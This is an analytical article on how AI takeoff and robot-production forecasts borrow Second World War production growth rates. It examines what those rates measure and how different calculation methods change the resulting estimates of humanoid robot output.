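# Wartime production growth rates in forecasts of AI compute and takeoff

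## Which forecasts use wartime production figures, and for what

During the Second World War, the United States and its allies increased their output of aircraft, tanks and other war goods several times over within a few years. AI forecasters now cite that record because they are partly forecasting manufacturing. A developer can copy an AI program almost instantly, but the chips that run it and any robots it controls are made in factories, which also have to be built.

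*Compute* is the computing power available to train and run AI. Forecasters often measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (common in data centres) that would give the same processing performance. *Takeoff* is the transition from AI that does some human work to AI that does all of it and more. Forecasters disagree widely about how long it would take. An *industrial explosion* is self-reinforcing growth of physical production, which could begin once machines can build more machines without human labour. Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves AI. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later and run more slowly. A developer that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies in parallel, but the inventor of a perfect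 humanoid robot would wait years for a million of them to be built.

Factories therefore determine much of the speed of the later part of a takeoff. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario, has superintelligent AI working in data centres by the end of 2027 and a robot industry producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Whether the second date is believable depends largely on how fast existing plants can convert to making robots and how fast new ones can be built.

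Current sales are a poor guide to how fast robot production could grow. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) put 2025 production of humanoid robots at about 16,000, with output doubling every six months. They warn against relying on this trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The market would be different for a humanoid that could do most manual jobs at a fraction of a worker's cost. The relevant precedents are therefore demand shocks, which are sudden, large and lasting increases in what buyers or governments want.

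The best-known wartime production figures in these forecasts come from 1940 to 1945. A favourite example is Willow Run, the bomber factory that the US government asked Ford to build, which was producing a bomber an hour three years after the request. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander attributes this speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented people in charge, and Ford's existing capacity to build and staff factories. Alexander expects superintelligent AI to attract the money, support and factories, and to provide the talent itself. AI 2027 goes further and supposes that AI could do in one year what took three years in the 1940s, but Alexander says he is sceptical of this.

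Forethought points to solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as slower, peacetime precedents. All three have doubled about every two years.

### Growth rates, stocks and flows

An annual production multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's. Denain and Rivière give American fighter aircraft a wartime multiplier of 2.8x, meaning that output nearly tripled each year. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the multiplier. For 2.8 the logarithm is about 1.49, so fighter output doubled roughly every 8 months. Before the shock the multiplier was 1.25x, a doubling about every 37 months. Because growth compounds, output rises 8-fold in three years at 2x but 22-fold at 2.8x.

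All of these rates describe a flow, the quantity that factories produce in a year. A stock is the quantity in existence, and it usually changes more slowly. Suppose an air force owns 1,000 aircraft and its suppliers build 100 a year. If the suppliers raise output to 280 a year, production grows 2.8x, but the fleet grows by only 28 per cent that year, to 1,280, ignoring losses.

Discussions of AI hardware easily confuse the compute added in a given period (a flow) with total installed compute (a stock). Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. The total stock of AI chips grows at a similar rate because so much of it is new. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to AI 2027, projects that 100 million H100-equivalents will exist at the end of 2027, 60 million of them produced that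 year. In older industries the two growth rates are not similar, so a forecaster who confuses them will get the wrong rate.

### Four jobs for one figure

A forecaster can use a wartime production figure in at least four ways, which give different results. Suppose a hypothetical product has an output of 100,000 units a year, growing 1.5x annually. Without a demand shock, output reaches about 340,000 units a year after three years. Now suppose there is a demand shock, and the forecaster uses fighter aircraft as the comparison. Their production grew 1.25x a year before the shock and 2.8x a year after it.

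Used as a growth ceiling, 2.8x limits output after three years to about 2.2 million units, however much buyers can or will pay. Actual output could be much lower.

A forecaster who wants a multiplier on today's growth needs both fighter rates. Dividing 2.8 by 1.25 gives an acceleration ratio of 2.24. The invented product's own 1.5x then becomes 3.36x, and after three years output reaches 3.8 million, well above the supposed ceiling. The result exceeds the ceiling for any product already growing faster than fighter production was before the shock (1.25x a year), and falls below it for any product growing more slowly. Robotic arms, whose output doubles about every eight years, grow more slowly than that, while AI chips grow much faster.

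The figure can also serve as a plausibility check on a result from another method. If an engineering model of the hypothetical product predicts 1.5 million units after three years, that implies growth of about 2.5x a year, which is within what fighter production achieved, so the forecaster keeps the result. A prediction of 10 million implies 4.6x a year. Fighters never sustained that rate in Denain and Rivière's figures, but American synthetic rubber did, growing at 4.65x from a base near zero. Whether a forecast passes therefore depends on which product it is compared with, and passing doesn't change the forecast but only makes it somewhat less surprising.

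A spending benchmark doesn't need a growth rate. The forecaster takes the share of GDP that a country once spent on an urgent project, applies it to today's economy, and calculates what the money would buy. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts peak spending on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, at 0.4% of US GDP, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy. That sum would buy 1.2 million units of the invented product at $100,000 each or 6.1 million at $20,000, so the result depends heavily on the assumed price. The calculation indicates how much a determined government might spend, but not whether suppliers could deliver.

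### What the forecasts do with the record

Denain and Rivière make the most explicit use of wartime growth rates. They compare annual growth multipliers before and after six demand shocks, four from the Second World War and two from the war in Ukraine, and conclude that the most comparable cases sped growth up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They then apply that factor to the current growth of several kinds of robot. They do not present the result as a limit. They take the cases as evidence that growth of this size is physically achievable, and leave open whether and how faster growth could be achieved. They are also unsure whether the comparison makes their estimate too low or too high. Demand for robots that replace manual labour could be far larger than any of the six shocks, but a wartime government can order whole industries to change what they make.

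Two other forecasts rely more on converting existing factories to a different product than on any growth rate. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025) pointed to the car companies that switched to planes and tanks within years, and estimated that the world's car plants could be converted to make about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, starts from the same episode. Both use it as a loose plausibility check, to show that a changeover on this scale has happened before. They then assume that superintelligent management would beat the historical pace, by 2 to 10 times in Todd's guess and by about 5 times in *AI 2027*. Neither derives its final figure from a wartime output series.

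Berg and Ho, also writing for Epoch AI, do the spending calculation and convert the money into the size of an AI training run. Their second benchmark, the Apollo moon programme at 0.8% of GDP, is from peacetime.

The input-output growth model in Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own machines and buildings. It is based on input-output tables, which are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The model gives a doubling time of roughly one year without using a wartime growth rate. One of its settings, described in the first part of Binder's technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, has every plant staffed around the clock "as in wartime mobilization". The second part uses wartime figures indirectly, because its "sanity check" compares the model's early robot production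 with Epoch AI's estimates, which rest partly on wartime cases from the 1940s.

None of the five forecasts treats a wartime rate as the fastest attainable, and explicit claims that it is a hard limit are hard to find. The closest is a remark in the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?* Daniel Kokotajlo had suggested that a wartime-style effort run by humans might raise robot output from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years. Todd replied that tenfold growth every year for five years was more than the war economy had managed, but he offered this only as a reason for doubt. Another comment in the thread argues that if superintelligence runs the build-up, wartime speed, adjusted upward, should be the lower bound, and the upper bound has to come from physics or biology.

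Binder's "maximum" rate is the maximum within the model, but it is based on present-day production methods. Binder considers it conservative for anyone who expects technology to improve as well.

AI 2027 does not use wartime precedent to forecast chip production. Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow about 2.25x a year through 2027, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35x and higher chip output a factor of 1.65x. The second factor depends chiefly on how fast manufacturers can expand advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory in one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Dean's yearly production figures rise between 2.2x and 2.4x a year, close to the 2.5x that Epoch AI has since estimated for new capacity. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) likewise finds that chip production is becoming the tightest constraint on new compute,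 and adds that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Because AI 2027 bases its compute forecast on chip supply limits and its robot forecast on an analogy with the war, a reader can reject either forecast without rejecting the other.

| Forecast | Figure or episode cited | Job done |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, robot scale-up | Car makers' switch to planes and tanks; no growth rate | Plausibility check on conversion, then a guess of 2–10 times faster |
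| Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI 2027 | Conversion of civilian factories to war production; no growth rate | Plausibility check on conversion, then about 5 times faster |
| Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI's robot report | Multipliers before and after six demand shocks, such as 1.25x to 2.8x for US fighters | Multiplier on today's growth |
| Berg and Ho, Epoch AI's national-project estimate | Manhattan Project at 0.4% of GDP; Apollo at 0.8% | Benchmark for spending |
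| Binder, input-output growth model | Round-the-clock staffing; Epoch AI's robot estimates | Plausibility check, at second hand |

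## How one wartime record yields different growth rates

Denain and Rivière's 2.8x for American fighters is one of several growth rates that can be calculated from the wartime aircraft programme. Over roughly the same years, American aircraft output grew about 1.7x a year in number of planes and 2.5x a year in weight, while output by value grew 3.5x in its best single year. Compounded over three years, those rates would multiply output by about 5, 16 and 43. None of the rates is wrong, but each depends on a choice about what to count and over which months, and a forecaster who uses the rate also adopts that choice.

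The War Production Board, which directed American war production, published annual figures in *War Production in 1944* (1945). The aircraft and munitions series are in dollars but measure quantity. The Board multiplied the number of each item by its August 1943 cost, so price changes do not affect the totals.

| Output | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Annual multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, $ billion | 1.8 | 6.3 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 3.5x, 2.1x, 1.3x |
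| All munitions, $ billion | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 | 3.7x, 1.8x, 1.1x |
| Synthetic rubber, thousand long tons | 8 | 22 | 232 | 753 | 2.7x, 10.3x, 3.3x |
| Aluminium ingot, million pounds | 807 | 1,413 | 2,361 | 2,179 | 1.8x, 1.7x, 0.9x |
| Steel ingot, million tons | 83 | 86 | 89 | 90 | 1.04x, 1.03x, 1.01x |

Aircraft output would double in under 7 months at the 1942 growth rate, in 11.5 months at the 1943 rate and in 33 months at the 1944 rate. For munitions as a whole, the corresponding doubling times were 6 months, 14 months and more than 8 years.

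### Planes, pounds and dollars

American factories built 96,359 planes in 1944. According to the War Production Board, that was four times as many as in the eighteen months from July 1940 to December 1941, and the total weight of their airframes (the aircraft without engines) was ten times as high. Adjusted for the different lengths of the two periods, the yearly rate rose about 6-fold in planes and 15-fold in weight. The midpoints of the periods are three and a quarter years apart, so production grew roughly 1.7x a year in planes and 2.3x in weight, with doubling times of 15 and 10 months.

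The two rates differ because the planes got bigger. The average airframe grew from about 3,900 pounds to about 9,900 as production moved towards four-engine bombers. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, covers a longer period and reports that the weight of military airframes produced rose by more than 4,000% between 1940 and 1944. That is at least a 41-fold increase in four years, or 2.5x a year, which means doubling every 9 months. The horsepower of combat engines produced rose by more than 2,800%, or 2.3x a year.

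For most forecasting purposes, weight is a better measure of the industry's growth than the number of planes. A four-engine bomber needed far more floor space, material and labour than a fighter, so counting planes misses much of the added work. The count is the right measure when the question is how many separate machines the factories built.

Value at fixed cost is meant to account for differences in complexity as well as size, but Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, illustrates a weakness with two bombers. The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24 over their production runs. If a plant switched from making 100 B-24s a year to making 100 B-29s, its output at fixed cost would triple even though it made the same number of planes. Whether real output tripled would depend on whether one B-29 was worth three B-24s. The B-29 flew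 further and carried more, but the government was the only buyer, so no market set a price for the difference. Wartime economists at the Commerce Department lacked the data to settle such questions, so they assumed that munitions prices were flat.

### The first year, the best year and the last

Starting from a year with very little production can raise a growth rate more than any other choice. Factories built one P-47 fighter in 1941, 532 in 1942, 4,428 in 1943 and 7,065 in 1944, which gives multipliers of 532x, 8.3x and 1.6x. The first is clearly unsuitable for a forecast, and the second also mostly reflects how recently production had begun. Landing craft production rose from 8,000 displacement tons in 1941 to 230,000 in 1942, a multiplier of 29x.

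Synthetic rubber production grew an average of 4.5x a year from 1941 to 1944, the fastest growth in the table, and it too started from almost nothing. The United States needed synthetic rubber because Japan's conquests in South-East Asia had cut off 97% of its natural rubber supply (Field 2023, *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*). In 1944 the country made 753,000 tons of synthetic rubber, almost as much as the roughly 781,000 long tons of natural rubber it had consumed in 1941.

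A slump in the base year also raises the growth rate, but by less. *The Rise in Total Output of Industrial Materials* (Moore 1944), a chapter of a National Bureau of Economic Research study, presents an index of 47 commodities such as steel, petroleum and cotton. The index rose 35% from 1939 to 1942, a little over 10% a year. Starting from the recession year of 1938 raises the rate to 12.6% a year, and starting from 1937, a better year, lowers it to 5.6%. Moore estimated that the capacity idle in 1938 was enough by itself to raise output by 23%.

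*McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9* argues on this basis that there was no production "miracle" at all. It notes that total industrial production rose 25% from 1941 to 1945, compared with 53% in the peacetime years from 1921 to 1925. The warning about depressed bases is sound, but the comparison illustrates it poorly because 1921 was itself a deep slump, in which the Federal Reserve's pre-1940 index of industrial production fell 23%, and 1945 includes the months after the fighting ended.

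The growth rate also depends on whether one uses the average over several years or the best single year. Aircraft output at fixed cost grew 2.1x a year from 1941 to 1944, 2.7x a year from 1941 to 1943, and 3.5x from 1941 to 1942. The 3.5x figure compares a full year of war with 1941, when the country was at peace until December.

Monthly figures widen the range further. Moore (1944), in *Industrial Materials Output and Total Industrial Production in Peace and War*, reports the War Production Board's monthly munitions index, which stood at 23 in July 1940, 64 in July 1941 and 100 in November 1941, and averaged 320 over 1942. The index rose 2.8x from July 1940 to July 1941. From November 1941 to the middle of 1942 it rose roughly 3.2x in seven or eight months, a pace of about 6x a year if sustained. The annual averages for 1941 and 1942 give growth of 4.5x, but the Board's own later table gives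 3.7x for the same period, presumably because it values or covers the goods differently.

Annual totals can also hide a decline. P-47 output was 1.6 times as high in 1944 as in 1943, but the annualized production rate fell from 7,728 in the first quarter of 1944 to 6,060 in the last.

Total munitions output followed a similar course. Field dates the peak of economic mobilisation to November 1943. In the online appendix to *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021) plot the army's monthly deliveries at fixed unit costs. These deliveries level off in 1943–44 and fall in 1945. In the War Production Board's figures, munitions output fell from an annual rate of $63.6 billion in the first quarter of 1944 to $59.9 billion in the fourth.

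Whether to include this plateau in a growth rate depends on why growth stopped. For aircraft, the main reason seems to have been that the services needed less. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* concludes that in 1944 the country had the facilities to make more munitions than it did, but "the requirements did not exist". Planners cut the aircraft programme during the year, and employment in the plants under army supervision fell by more than 20%. Shortages also played some part. The War Production Board described manpower as the only really tight resource of 1944, and admitted that some of its targets had been cut because production could not expand as fast as the services wished.

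On balance, 1944 is weak evidence about how fast factories can grow, so forecasters estimating that should leave it out of the average. They should include it when estimating how much a crash programme delivers over its whole life, because demand for most things is eventually met.

### When the ramp began

American mobilisation peaked just under two years after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and three and a half years after May 1940, when President Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 planes a year. Foreign orders had started the expansion even earlier.

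Britain and France ordered more than 1,500 American planes between the spring of 1938 and September 1939, and planned British purchases passed 14,000 by the autumn of 1940. By February 1941 the two governments had also committed $123 million to plant extensions and faster production, and their orders had roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, this foreign money brought forward the peak of American aircraft output by as much as a year. Floor space in airframe, engine and propeller plants grew from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million two years later. It reached 117 million by January 1943 and 175 million that December.

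The American government's own programme started more slowly. In the summer of 1940 Congress was debating limits on profits and the tax treatment of new factories, and manufacturers would not sign contracts until it had finished. Seven weeks after Congress voted the money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33.

A new assembly plant took an average of 31 months from the start of construction to reach full operation, including 18 months to produce its first acceptable plane. Enlarging a plant already in production took about 21 months. When Japan attacked, none of the new combat-plane factories authorised since June 1940 had produced an aircraft. Production therefore depended on older plants, many of them recently enlarged, through 1942, and most of the new plants reached full operation in 1943.

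Field reports that by Pearl Harbor only about 1 in 12 of the roughly 300,000 aircraft built between 1940 and the end of the war had been completed, and barely 5% of real defence spending had taken place. Field uses these figures persuasively against the belief that the economy was already close to full mobilisation. But they measure finished output, and by December 1941 much of the capacity behind the next two years' growth was already built, under construction or on order. A forecaster could easily misread the figures as showing that the ramp began that month.

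The 3.5x growth of 1942 came from an industry that had been preparing for two or three years. It is a fair comparison for a future industry whose orders are placed and whose buildings are going up. If construction has not started, the forecaster has to add the time before production begins. An 18-month wait for the first unit, as for a new aircraft plant, would halve the time left for growth in a three-year forecast.

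### Munitions and the rest of the economy

Munitions output roughly quadrupled between 1941 and 1942, while Moore's index of industrial materials stayed at 135 (1939 = 100). Steel production rose 4% and copper 8%, though aluminium, which aircraft needed in quantity, rose 75%. For the most part, the country was making about the same amount of materials and turning far more of it into weapons.

At 1939 prices, the War Production Board put total output at $111 billion in 1941 and $135 billion in 1944, growth of 6.7% a year. War output rose by $44 billion over those three years, while civilian output fell by $20 billion. That fall matched about 45% of the increase in war output, and growth in total output matched the other 55%. The share matched by falling civilian output was higher in 1942, at $16 billion of a $26 billion increase.

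Consumers as a group gave up less than this suggests, since their spending at constant prices fell only from $69.7 billion to $68.3 billion. Their spending on durable goods did fall from $6.0 billion to $2.3 billion after the government stopped car production. Most of the fall must therefore have come in civilian investment and other non-war spending. Some of the growth in the total also could not be repeated, because it came from putting unemployed people to work. Their number fell from 5 million in 1941 to 840,000 in 1944.

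These shares are less exact than they look. In the chapter on total industrial production, Moore argued that statisticians should give up trying to measure the total across the change from peace to war. A factory that made washing machines in 1941 and gun parts in 1942 has no common unit of output for the two years. Moore demonstrated the problem with the metal-fabricating industries, where by April 1943 more than half the employees worked in plants that had changed their main product. If output per worker in the converted plants was four-fifths of that in the others, their total output had risen 96% since June 1940. If it was equal, the rise was 122%, and if it was five-fourths, 154%. Moore thought one could find ample justification for any of the three.

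Estimates of total output vary for similar reasons. Total output grew 19% in 1942 according to Commerce Department figures that Moore cites, but 9% according to the War Production Board's later table. Both rates are far below the growth of munitions output. If the official figures overstate munitions output, as Field and some economists of the time suspected, they overstate growth in total output by the same amount, and reallocation accounts for more than 45% of the ramp.

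Reallocation also has a limit, which the growth rates of individual products do not show. War production made up 9% of total output in 1941 and 40% in 1944. If it had doubled again with no growth in total output, it would have made up 80%. A product can grow 3x a year while it is small compared with the industries it draws workers, metal and machine tools from. After that, it can grow only about as fast as those inputs do. A forecaster who applies a munitions multiplier to a new product should therefore check how large that product would be by the end of the period and what it would have displaced.

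### Did the factories become more efficient?

Economists disagree about whether wartime factories learned to make far more with the same workers and machines. If they did, some of the increase in production was a real gain in productivity.

In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field argues that manufacturing as a whole became less productive. Field finds that total factor productivity, which is output divided by a combined total of labour and capital, fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945, and by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948.

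Field attributes the wartime fall in productivity mainly to the abrupt change in what factories made. American mass production relied on single-purpose machine tools. When the product changed, the plant shut down, workers scrapped the old tools and installed new ones, and everyone had to learn an unfamiliar job. Productivity dropped sharply in 1942, partly recovered in 1943 as people learned, and fell again in 1944 and 1945 with further product changes and a national labour shortage. Shortages of materials reduced productivity further, because firms hoarded supplies and production kept stopping and starting.

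Field converts the value of wartime output into a quantity using the prices of consumer goods. This is a difficult assumption because about 40% of manufacturing in 1944 went into munitions, which no consumer bought. Field concedes that the year-to-year estimates are less certain than the comparison between 1941 and 1948, both essentially peacetime years. The direction of the result is more believable than the exact figure of 5.1%.

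Evidence from inside aircraft plants supports the opposite conclusion. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) uses wartime monthly reports from 61 plants making 83 aircraft models. The reports recorded the hours of labour that went into the last plane delivered each month, so productivity could be measured in planes, without using prices.

Older studies found that hours per plane fell as a plant built more planes. They did not establish whether practice made plants efficient or whether the government gave its orders to plants that were already improving. Ilzetzki looked at changes in demand that had nothing to do with any particular plant. When military strategy called for more bombers, for example, orders rose for every plant that built them. Ilzetzki therefore used the national output of each broad type of aircraft, leaving out the production line under study, to isolate the effect of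 demand.

In the average plant, each extra 1% of demand raised total factor productivity by about a third of 1%. Taken at face value, this means a plant that doubled its output became about 26% more productive and needed about 59% more labour and capital. The effect was strongest in plants with the least slack. Plants that were already running their machines and workers hard saw 60% to 100% more productivity growth in the year after a rise in demand. Their managers moved from near-handmade production to assembly lines, sent more work to subcontractors and did more to prevent absenteeism and quitting.

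Other evidence also favours learning. *Machine Tools and Mass Production* (2016), which compares American and German metalworking, finds that productivity growth contributed substantially to the armaments boom in both countries. Lafond and colleagues reproduce indices showing that army contract prices fell for almost every branch of supply. Between January 1940 and December 1944, airframe plants expanded their floor space about 11-fold, while the weight of their output grew roughly 41-fold. Longer hours and extra shifts account for some of that difference.

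The two sides contradict each other less than the headlines suggest, because they measure different things. Ilzetzki measures improvement on a production line that keeps making the same aircraft. Field measures all of manufacturing, including the months when a plant is being retooled for its next product and the early months when its workers are still inexperienced at making it. Field accepts the data on learning but argues that the gains only partly made up for the losses from changing products. Both findings can hold for a plant that switches from the B-24 to the B-29. Its costs fall steadily during the B-24 run, jump at the switch, then fall steadily again, and the plant may end no more productive than it began.

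Ilzetzki's results give forecasters reason to expect that a plant making one stable design under heavy demand will improve quickly. Field's results are the better guide when designs change often or an industry has to switch products first. They also count against treating the rapid growth in munitions output as evidence that the whole economy can grow nearly as fast.

### The rates a careful reader could defend

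The aircraft record supports an average growth rate of about 2.1x to 2.7x a year over two to four years for an established industry under urgent demand, measured by weight or by value at fixed cost. The 2.8x rate for fighters is just above that range. Rates of 3.5x and more describe single years or products that started from almost nothing, and a forecaster who compounds them over several years is assuming growth that aircraft production as a whole did not sustain.

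| Question | Series and period | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast did the whole economy grow? | Total output, 1941–44 | 1.07x | Over 10 years |
| How fast did basic inputs grow? | Industrial materials, 1939–42 | 1.1x | 7 years |
| How fast did the number of aircraft built each year grow? | Planes, 1940–41 to 1944 | 1.7x | 15 months |
| What did the programme average, plateau included? | Aircraft at fixed cost, 1941–44 | 2.1x | 11 months |
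| How fast did the industry's physical output grow from its pre-war level? | Airframe weight, 1940–44 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| How fast did output grow while demand was still unmet? | Aircraft at fixed cost, 1941–43 | 2.7x | 8 months |
| What was the best year, with plants already enlarged? | Aircraft at fixed cost, 1941–42 | 3.5x | 7 months |
| How fast can a new product replace one that has vanished? | Synthetic rubber, 1941–44 | 4.5x | 5 to 6 months |

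## Epoch AI's estimate of robot production after a demand shock

In April 2026 Denain and Rivière published two estimates of how fast robot production could grow if humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual work cheaply. For a shock at the end of 2027, the first estimate applies the speed-up from past demand shocks to today's growth and gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The second is based on factory construction times and the supply of parts, and gives 5 to 10 million.

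The historical result depends heavily on how a forecaster calculates the speed-up and on how fast humanoid robot production would have grown without a shock.

### Six demand shocks

The table gives the multipliers Denain and Rivière report for each case, and the acceleration ratios and doubling times that follow from them. FPV (first-person-view) drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link.

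| Case | Annual multiplier, before and after | Acceleration ratio | Doubling time in months, before and after | Times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25x, 2.8x | 2.24 | 37, 8 | 4.6 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x, 4.47x | 1.74 | 8.8, 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x, 1.91x | 1.45 | 30, 13 | 2.3 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x, 4.65x | 4.65 | no growth, 5.4 | No finite value |
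| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11x, 1.32x | 1.19 | 80, 30 | 2.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0x, 1.7x | 1.7 | no growth, 16 | No finite value |

Denain and Rivière don't list the "most comparable cases" behind their range of 1.4 to 2.2, but the range runs from Soviet tanks at the low end to American fighters at the high end, with American tanks and artillery shells in between. Including the other two cases, drones at the low end and synthetic rubber at the high end, would widen the range to 1.2 to 4.65.

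Leaving out rubber makes technical sense, because rubber is a bulk chemical and a humanoid is an assembly of precision parts from many suppliers. But rubber resembles humanoids more closely than fighters do in how demand arrives. Americans had little use for synthetic rubber while they could import natural rubber, and the CIA's *Strategic Materials in World War II* attributes the need for a crash programme to the Allies' failure to stockpile natural rubber. Demand then came all at once, from a large market that already existed. A humanoid that could do manual work would similarly meet sudden demand from the existing labour market.

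The drone figure probably understates how strongly producers responded, because it covers the whole world and the shock hit mainly one country. In ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, Cat Buchatskiy puts Ukrainian output of all kinds of drone at about 3,000 in February 2022. Denain and Rivière put the later output of FPV drones at over 2 million a year. Even if the 3,000 is a monthly figure and the increase took the full four years to 2026, output grew about 2.7x a year, against 1.32x for the world. But Buchatskiy adds that 99% of the early drones were imported as complete systems, so much of the later growth may have been in assembly.

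The list omits countries that expanded production more slowly. According to *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*, Germany made 1,450 tanks in 1940 and the United States made 309. At the American growth rate of 4.47x a year, German output would have reached about 29,000 tanks a year by 1942, but Germany made fewer than 29,500 in the whole war. Including Germany would have lowered the average, although shortages of material and labour, and later bombing, limited German production in ways that would not apply to a commercial robot boom. In a separate notes document, Denain and Rivière discuss less similar cases, including satellites, the GLP-1 drugs used for diabetes and weight loss, and products that ran short during the Covid pandemic.

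### Multiplying growth or shortening the doubling time

Fighter production grew 2.24 times faster after the shock as measured by the acceleration ratio, and 4.6 times faster as measured by doubling time, which fell from 37 months to 8. Both calculations are correct. The second is the same as comparing the logarithms of the two growth multipliers, because doubling time is inversely proportional to a multiplier's logarithm.

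Whether American or Soviet tank production sped up more depends on the measure. American production is ahead on the acceleration ratio, at 1.74 against 1.45, but behind on doubling time, at 1.6 against 2.3.

When a forecaster applies the result to robots, the two measures represent different assumptions about what a demand shock does. Write *m* for a product's current annual multiplier, *r* for the acceleration ratio and *k* for the number of times by which the doubling time shortens:

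- Multiplying the multipliers gives a new rate of *m* × *r*. In logarithms this is log *m* + log *r*, so the shock adds the same amount of growth to every product.
- Shortening the doubling time gives a new rate of *m* to the power *k*. In logarithms this is *k* × log *m*, so the shock adds most to whatever was already growing fastest.

Denain and Rivière multiply current annual growth in robot production by 1.4 and 2.2. Production of quadrupeds (four-legged robots, used mostly for inspection and security) now doubles every 10 months, or grows 2.3x a year. The two multipliers raise that to 3.2x and 5.1x, with doubling times of about 7 and 5 months. The published range is 5 to 8 months. Production of robotic arms now doubles every 98 months, or grows only 1.09x a year. The same multipliers raise that to 1.5x and 2.4x, with doubling times of about 20 and 10 months. For arms, wheeled robots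 and drones as a group, Denain and Rivière give 10 to 16 months.

If a shock instead divided doubling times by 1.4 to 2.2, quadruped production would double every 4.5 to 7 months, nearly the same as under the published method. Robotic arm production would double every 45 to 70 months, about four times as long as under the published method.

That comparison isolates the effect of the formula by keeping the range of 1.4 to 2.2, which comes from dividing multipliers. A forecaster who preferred logarithms would instead use the change in doubling times, which became 1.6 to 4.6 times shorter for the three wartime vehicles that span that range.

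| Robot type | Doubling time now | Multiplier × 1.4–2.2 | Doubling time ÷ 1.4–2.2 | Doubling time ÷ 1.6–4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupeds | 10 months | 5–7 | 4.5–7 | 2–6 |
| Drones | 33 months | 8–14 | 15–24 | 7–21 |
| Wheeled robots | 42 months | 8–16 | 19–30 | 9–26 |
| Robotic arms | 98 months | 10–20 | 45–70 | 21–62 |

Denain and Rivière's method is better than the logarithmic method for mature products. Shell production was flat before the Ukraine war and then grew 1.7x a year. Under the logarithmic method, a product with no growth would stay flat whatever the demand, which is wrong for shells and synthetic rubber. The logarithmic method also fails for products that are already growing fast. If the quadrupeds' doubling time became 4.6 times shorter, as happened with fighters, their production would grow 46x a year.

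A simpler procedure ignores earlier growth rates and assumes that robot production would grow as fast as the wartime industries did. Production of the three vehicles grew by factors of 1.91, 2.8 and 4.47 a year, doubling every 13, 8 and 6 months respectively, and the procedure applies these same rates to every type of robot. This works reasonably well for robotic arms but badly for quadrupeds, because their production already grows faster than Soviet tank production did and a surge in demand should not slow it down.

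The six cases provide only weak grounds for choosing between this procedure and the acceleration ratio. If a product's earlier growth were a good guide to its growth after a shock, dividing post-shock growth by earlier growth should bring the cases closer together. It does for the three wartime vehicles, but not across all six cases, where the ratios range from 1.2 to 4.65 and the post-shock multipliers from 1.3 to 4.65.

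### Checking the fighter and tank figures

Denain and Rivière give the data behind their multipliers only in the notes document, and their main text doesn't give the years each multiplier covers. Readers can check the two American vehicle cases against official production tables.

The Army Air Forces' statistics in *Aircraft and Equipment* record 1,689 fighters accepted from factories in 1940, 4,421 in 1941, 10,780 in 1942, 24,005 in 1943 and 38,895 in 1944. Output grew 2.6x, 2.4x, 2.2x and 1.6x in successive years. No year reached 2.8x, and the average from 1940 to 1943 was 2.4x. An earlier starting year might explain the difference, because output of about 390 fighters in 1939 would give average growth of 2.8x a year through 1943. With 2.4x, the acceleration ratio for fighters falls from 2.24 to 1.94. Compounded over three years, this lowers the top of the humanoid estimate from 34 million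 a year to 23 million.

*Procurement* (Crawford and Cook, 1952), a statistical volume for the US Army's history of the war, lists 331 tank deliveries from July 1939 to December 1940, 4,052 in 1941, 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943. Growth from 331 to 29,497 in three years is 4.47x a year, which matches the published multiplier. The post-shock period therefore seems to run from 1940 to 1943, with a 1940 figure that covers eighteen months of deliveries. Nearly all the growth came in 1941 and 1942. Deliveries rose by only 18% in 1943 and fell by 40% to 17,565 in 1944. From 1941 to 1943, they grew 2.7x a year.

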